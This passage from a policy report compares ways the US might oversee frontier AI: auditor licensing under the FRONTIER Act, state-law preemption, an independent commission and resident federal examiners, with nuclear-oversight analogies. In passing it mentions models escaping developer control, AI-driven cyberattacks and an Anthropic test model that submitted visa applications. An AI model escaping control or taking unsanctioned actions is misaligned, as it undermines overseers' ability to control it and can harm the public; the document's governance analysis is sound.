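In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a more ambitious draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Transformer reported that the bipartisan draft would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, authorise $100 million for it and let it license private auditors. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the centre's director.

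Each auditor would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough to make the expected benefits of its model outweigh the "catastrophic risk". The draft defines this risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several ways, including by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

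This standard is hard for auditors to apply because they must weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Suppose a model might speed up the search for new drugs but also has a small chance of helping to start an epidemic. Two competent auditors could agree about the danger and still reach opposite verdicts because one expected greater benefits from the drugs. A very useful model could also pass despite a risk that most people would find alarming.

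Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations, a weakness the nuclear safety board shares. The evidence for outside auditors is GAO's 2007 comparison of security ratings, in which independent inspectors were much stricter than the NNSA's own site offices. But a developer would hire its own auditor, while the weapons sites didn't choose those inspectors.

The draft never became a formal bill, and in July Obernolte put its auditing plan into the FRONTIER Act, the bill that would make companies report stolen weights. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a version in which an under secretary licenses the auditors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, sets out how the duties grow with a company's size:

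| Developer | Size | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish information and report incidents |
| Large | Also has $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also register, publish a safety plan and have a yearly audit |
| Very large | $5 billion and $10 billion on the same measures | Also keep a licensed auditor for continuous assessment |

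About five companies would be in the top group.

### The dispute over state laws

The June draft failed mainly because it would have overridden state laws. For three years, states could not have regulated how companies develop models, though they could still have regulated how people use them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would have left the subject of safety laws in California, New York and Illinois to the federal government. According to Transformer, most Democrats thought the preemption went too far.

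In September, senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

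In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler 2026: *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Responding to her for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) called for minimum federal standards that states could exceed.

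When federal law overrides state law may matter as much as the final division of power between the federal government and the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that outside audits depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet. If Congress overrode state laws as soon as it passed a bill, companies might have no working rules for several years. A sensible compromise would be to override a state law only once licensed auditors had started doing the equivalent federal work.

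### A move to Energy, Defense or State

Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the centre out of the Commerce Department because that department's main purpose is economic growth. Transformer reported that they had discussed the Energy, Defense and State departments as alternatives. These talks were preliminary, and no move was imminent.

The bill that comes closest to this is from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department (*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, Sen. Hawley's office, 2025). It would leave the Commerce centre where it is. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would also tell the Energy Department to draw up options for government control, "including potential nationalization",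 if tests suggested that artificial superintelligence was likely to arise.

The Energy Department has laboratories, cleared staff and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Naval Reactors, a technical programme inside the department, has done excellent work for decades. However, the department would be testing models that its weapons designers want to use. A similar conflict of interest at the weapons plants led Congress to create the nuclear safety board.

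The Defense Department has the same conflict of interest because it is a customer, and it is in a dispute with Anthropic. The State Department could negotiate joint testing with other countries but would have to borrow laboratories. Any move would also take time. The NNSA was still closing its inherited operations offices almost three years after it opened, and AI models will change a great deal in three years.

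### A laboratory run by a contractor

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes another way to get experts without moving the testing centre. The Commerce Department would pay an outside organisation to run a research laboratory, as the Energy Department does at Los Alamos, and the centre would help to oversee it.

The main advantage of a contractor-run laboratory is that it could pay more than the civil service. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the limit on most government salaries, and senior researchers earn at least five times the limit. A contractor could also offer researchers the freedom to publish. A small laboratory might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares a full-sized one to a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.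 Recent laboratories of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up.

The weapons laboratories' scientific record supports this idea, but their security record counts against it. The Federation acknowledges that the Energy Department tightened supervision of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and then faced complaints of micromanagement. It cites experts who think the best sponsors decide "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory.

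Letting contractors decide how to do their work is good advice for research but dangerous for security. Federal officials at Y-12 thought they were not supposed to evaluate how the contractors worked, and broken security cameras went unrepaired. The Commerce Department could let an AI laboratory choose its own experiments while checking how it guards model weights.

### A body run by the industry

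Bloomberg reported in July 2026 on an idea for a self-regulatory body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Stockbrokers already fund a similar private organisation, which writes rules for them and punishes members who break them, under the SEC's supervision.

A self-regulatory body for AI could pay industry salaries and update its rules quickly. Naval Reactors offers some support for this design because it regulates itself successfully. But its engineers don't profit from selling reactors, and they work for a Navy whose sailors live beside the reactors. A closer parallel is Y-12, where officials relied on the contractor's reports about itself.

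The SEC would also struggle to catch a bad test. Its staff could check whether the industry body had followed its own procedures, but few of them would know whether it had asked a model the right questions about viruses.

### An independent commission or a new department

Representative Ro Khanna has proposed an independent commission, which would separate AI oversight from a department that promotes American business. Congress made a similar separation for nuclear power when it gave reactor licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

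The nuclear safety board has too few members to make formal recommendations. After the *Slaughter* ruling, a President could probably leave an AI commission in the same position by dismissing members.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers introduced a bill that would go further, permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A cabinet secretary would have the influence that Norman Augustine thought an independent weapons agency would lack, but reforms at the Energy Department often lapsed when a secretary left.

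### Federal examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026 that names no author, would place federal examiners inside the leading AI companies. First, NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a common scale of hazard levels within six months. The scale would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards.

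The examiners would then check whether a company's safeguards matched the level of each model. During development, they would have full access to the company's buildings and models, but they would have to stay out of content moderation and business decisions. The proposal also calls for stricter testing of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

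Naval Reactors' resident inspectors are a good precedent for AI examiners because they report to someone who can order a repair. The federal officials at Y-12 are an example to avoid, since they thought they had no power to order repairs and had come to identify with the plant. The proposal does not say which agency would employ the AI examiners or whether they could stop a test or a release. Without both answers, it is hard to predict which group they would resemble.

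Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Governing Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) has a similar plan. The government would set binding standards and send its own examiners to check that companies met them. Private auditors would help only once there was an audit market that could "resist capture".

### Dario Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September for companies to slow the improvement of their models. *'Hit the Brakes'* (Conley, 2026) reports that he cited recent cyberattacks by AI systems. Progressive lawmakers answered that Congress and regulators, not technology executives, should lead the effort.

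*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The government would hold the power to block training, and Congress could give it to almost any of the bodies described above. A Commerce Secretary could act within hours, as Howard Lutnick did in June, but might also act on a phone call from a business leader. Commissioners would have to discuss the case and vote, which would be slower but would leave a record of their reasons.

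Nuclear history suggests that a power to stop work can improve safety but can also be used by mistake. Naval Reactors requires technicians to stop a job when someone skips a step, which probably helps explain its safety record. But the costly shutdown at Los Alamos in 2004 was partly over two disks that never existed. An AI agency would also sometimes stop a training run over a false alarm, so the law should require it to review each stop order quickly.

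### The six questions applied

The table compares the designs on the six questions from the start of the report. Where a plan doesn't specify something, the entry describes the usual arrangement for that kind of body. Amodei's proposals have no row because the answers would depend on which body received the powers.

| Design | Who gives orders? | Who can remove the head? | Who controls the money? | Who checks it? | Who hears of failures? | Does it promote AI? |
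|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre written into law | Commerce Secretary, through NIST | Commerce Secretary | Congress, after a Commerce request | Inspector general, Congress | NIST, then the Secretary | Yes |
| Commerce office that licenses auditors | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Same | Same | Under secretary and some states, in the FRONTIER Act | Yes |
| Programme in Energy, Defense or State | That department's secretary | Same secretary | Congress, after that department's request | Same | That secretary; Congress yearly under Hawley's bill | Energy and Defense want to use it |
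| Contractor-run laboratory | Commerce, through a contract | The contractor | Commerce | The testing centre | Whoever the contract names | Yes, including exports |
| Industry body under the SEC | Its own board | Its own board | Probably member companies | SEC | Depends on its rules | Its members sell AI |
| Independent commission | Its members, by vote | President | Congress | Congress, courts | Depends on its law | Not if policing is its only job |
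| Department of AI | Its secretary and the President | President | Congress | Same | Depends on its law | Its main job is policing |
| Resident examiners | An agency not yet chosen | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency | Not specified | Not specified | Depends on the agency |

Leaving the Commerce Department would not by itself remove the conflict of interest. Under the June draft, for example, one of the centre's purposes would be to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI. Congress could delete that line without moving the centre. A commission could also end up promoting AI if a President ordered it to, as happened to the NRC with nuclear power.

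The entries in the column on failures are the vaguest. The proposals describe an AI company's duty to report an accident in much more detail than what the agency itself must do if it loses model weights or misses a dangerous capability. The law that created the NNSA had a similar gap.

### Capture by the largest developers

Critics of a powerful agency worry that the biggest AI companies would shape its rules to burden smaller rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Even OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* warns against "locking today's industry structure into law".

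The FRONTIER Act's size limits are a fair answer to this. A start-up that adapts someone else's model would usually have no obligations under the Act, and only about five companies, presumably including Amodei's, would need a permanent auditor.

But the size limits make another kind of capture more likely. An auditor with only five possible clients could go out of business after a strict report. The licensing office could reduce this risk by assigning auditors to companies and rotating them, with the companies paying into a common fund. Starting with government examiners, as Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests, would also help, though many could still hope for a much better paid job at a company they had inspected.

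### Slow approval

An agency that had to approve every model might delay useful products for months. Supporters of faster reactor licensing have complained about similar delays at the NRC for years, and the harm could be greater in AI, where a model may be out of date within a year.

The nuclear case suggests that staffing and procedure cause part of the delay. In *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (2026), Ashley Finan, an energy specialist at Columbia University, argues that faster environmental reviews would still leave problems with the commission's capacity and licensing procedures. In September a House committee unanimously approved six bills on issues including the commission's staffing, hearings and technical reviews. Finan thinks such reforms will last only if they keep safety oversight and public confidence intact.

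An AI agency with $20 million a year and a duty to approve every leading model would almost certainly be slow. Resident examiners could save time by starting their reviews during training. Congress could also set a deadline for each decision. If the agency missed the deadline, automatic permission to release would be reasonable for a small update, but not for a model that had already shown a serious ability to help build weapons.

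### Secrecy

The unpublished framework for the June order gives critics a recent example of closed government testing. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

This argument is stronger against an informal arrangement than against an agency with its own statute. Congress can require an agency to publish its rules, the criteria for its decisions and a summary of each result, while letting it keep test questions and attack methods secret. The November plan for resident examiners, for example, would make its hazard levels public.

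A publication rule would also need someone outside the agency to enforce it, as the nuclear safety board's trouble getting records suggests.

### Political misuse

An administration could use the power to block models to punish a company it disliked. This is the most serious objection, given the removal of Collin Burns from the testing centre and the June ban on Anthropic's models.

Supporters of an agency can reply that officials did both without one. Rasser argues for an "off-ramp" between doing nothing and shutting a model down. An agency could, for instance, first limit a model to certain customers or order a repair by a set date. A law could also require written evidence before each step and allow a quick court appeal.

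Such rules would make misuse harder, though a determined President could still choose a compliant head for the agency. Hawley's clause on nationalisation would only require the Energy Department to write down options, but a company might reasonably hesitate to show its best model to officials who were also studying whether to take it over.

### The Super Intelligence Force

While Congress considers these bills, the President's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, is also working out how the government should handle AI. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to settle the question (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends on 12 February 2027, after the new Congress has started work.

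Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. He and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run its work on an accord that Trump signed with AI executives in September and has called "morally binding". The members agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

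Only Congress can create an agency that licenses models or fines companies, but the task force could recommend one, and its views would probably influence Republicans who have not yet chosen between the bills. It could also advise Trump to give the testing centre's duties to another office. No law specifically establishes the centre, so the administration could carry out much of that advice without Congress.

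Outside groups are trying to influence the result. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

One structural decision is already under way. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

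A single place to report incidents would be useful, and the Defense Department can handle secret information. But the department's legal dispute with Anthropic gives the company a reason to report as little as it can. If the reporting system opens before Congress acts, companies and officials will get used to it, and a civilian agency created later might have to compete with the Defense Department for the reports.
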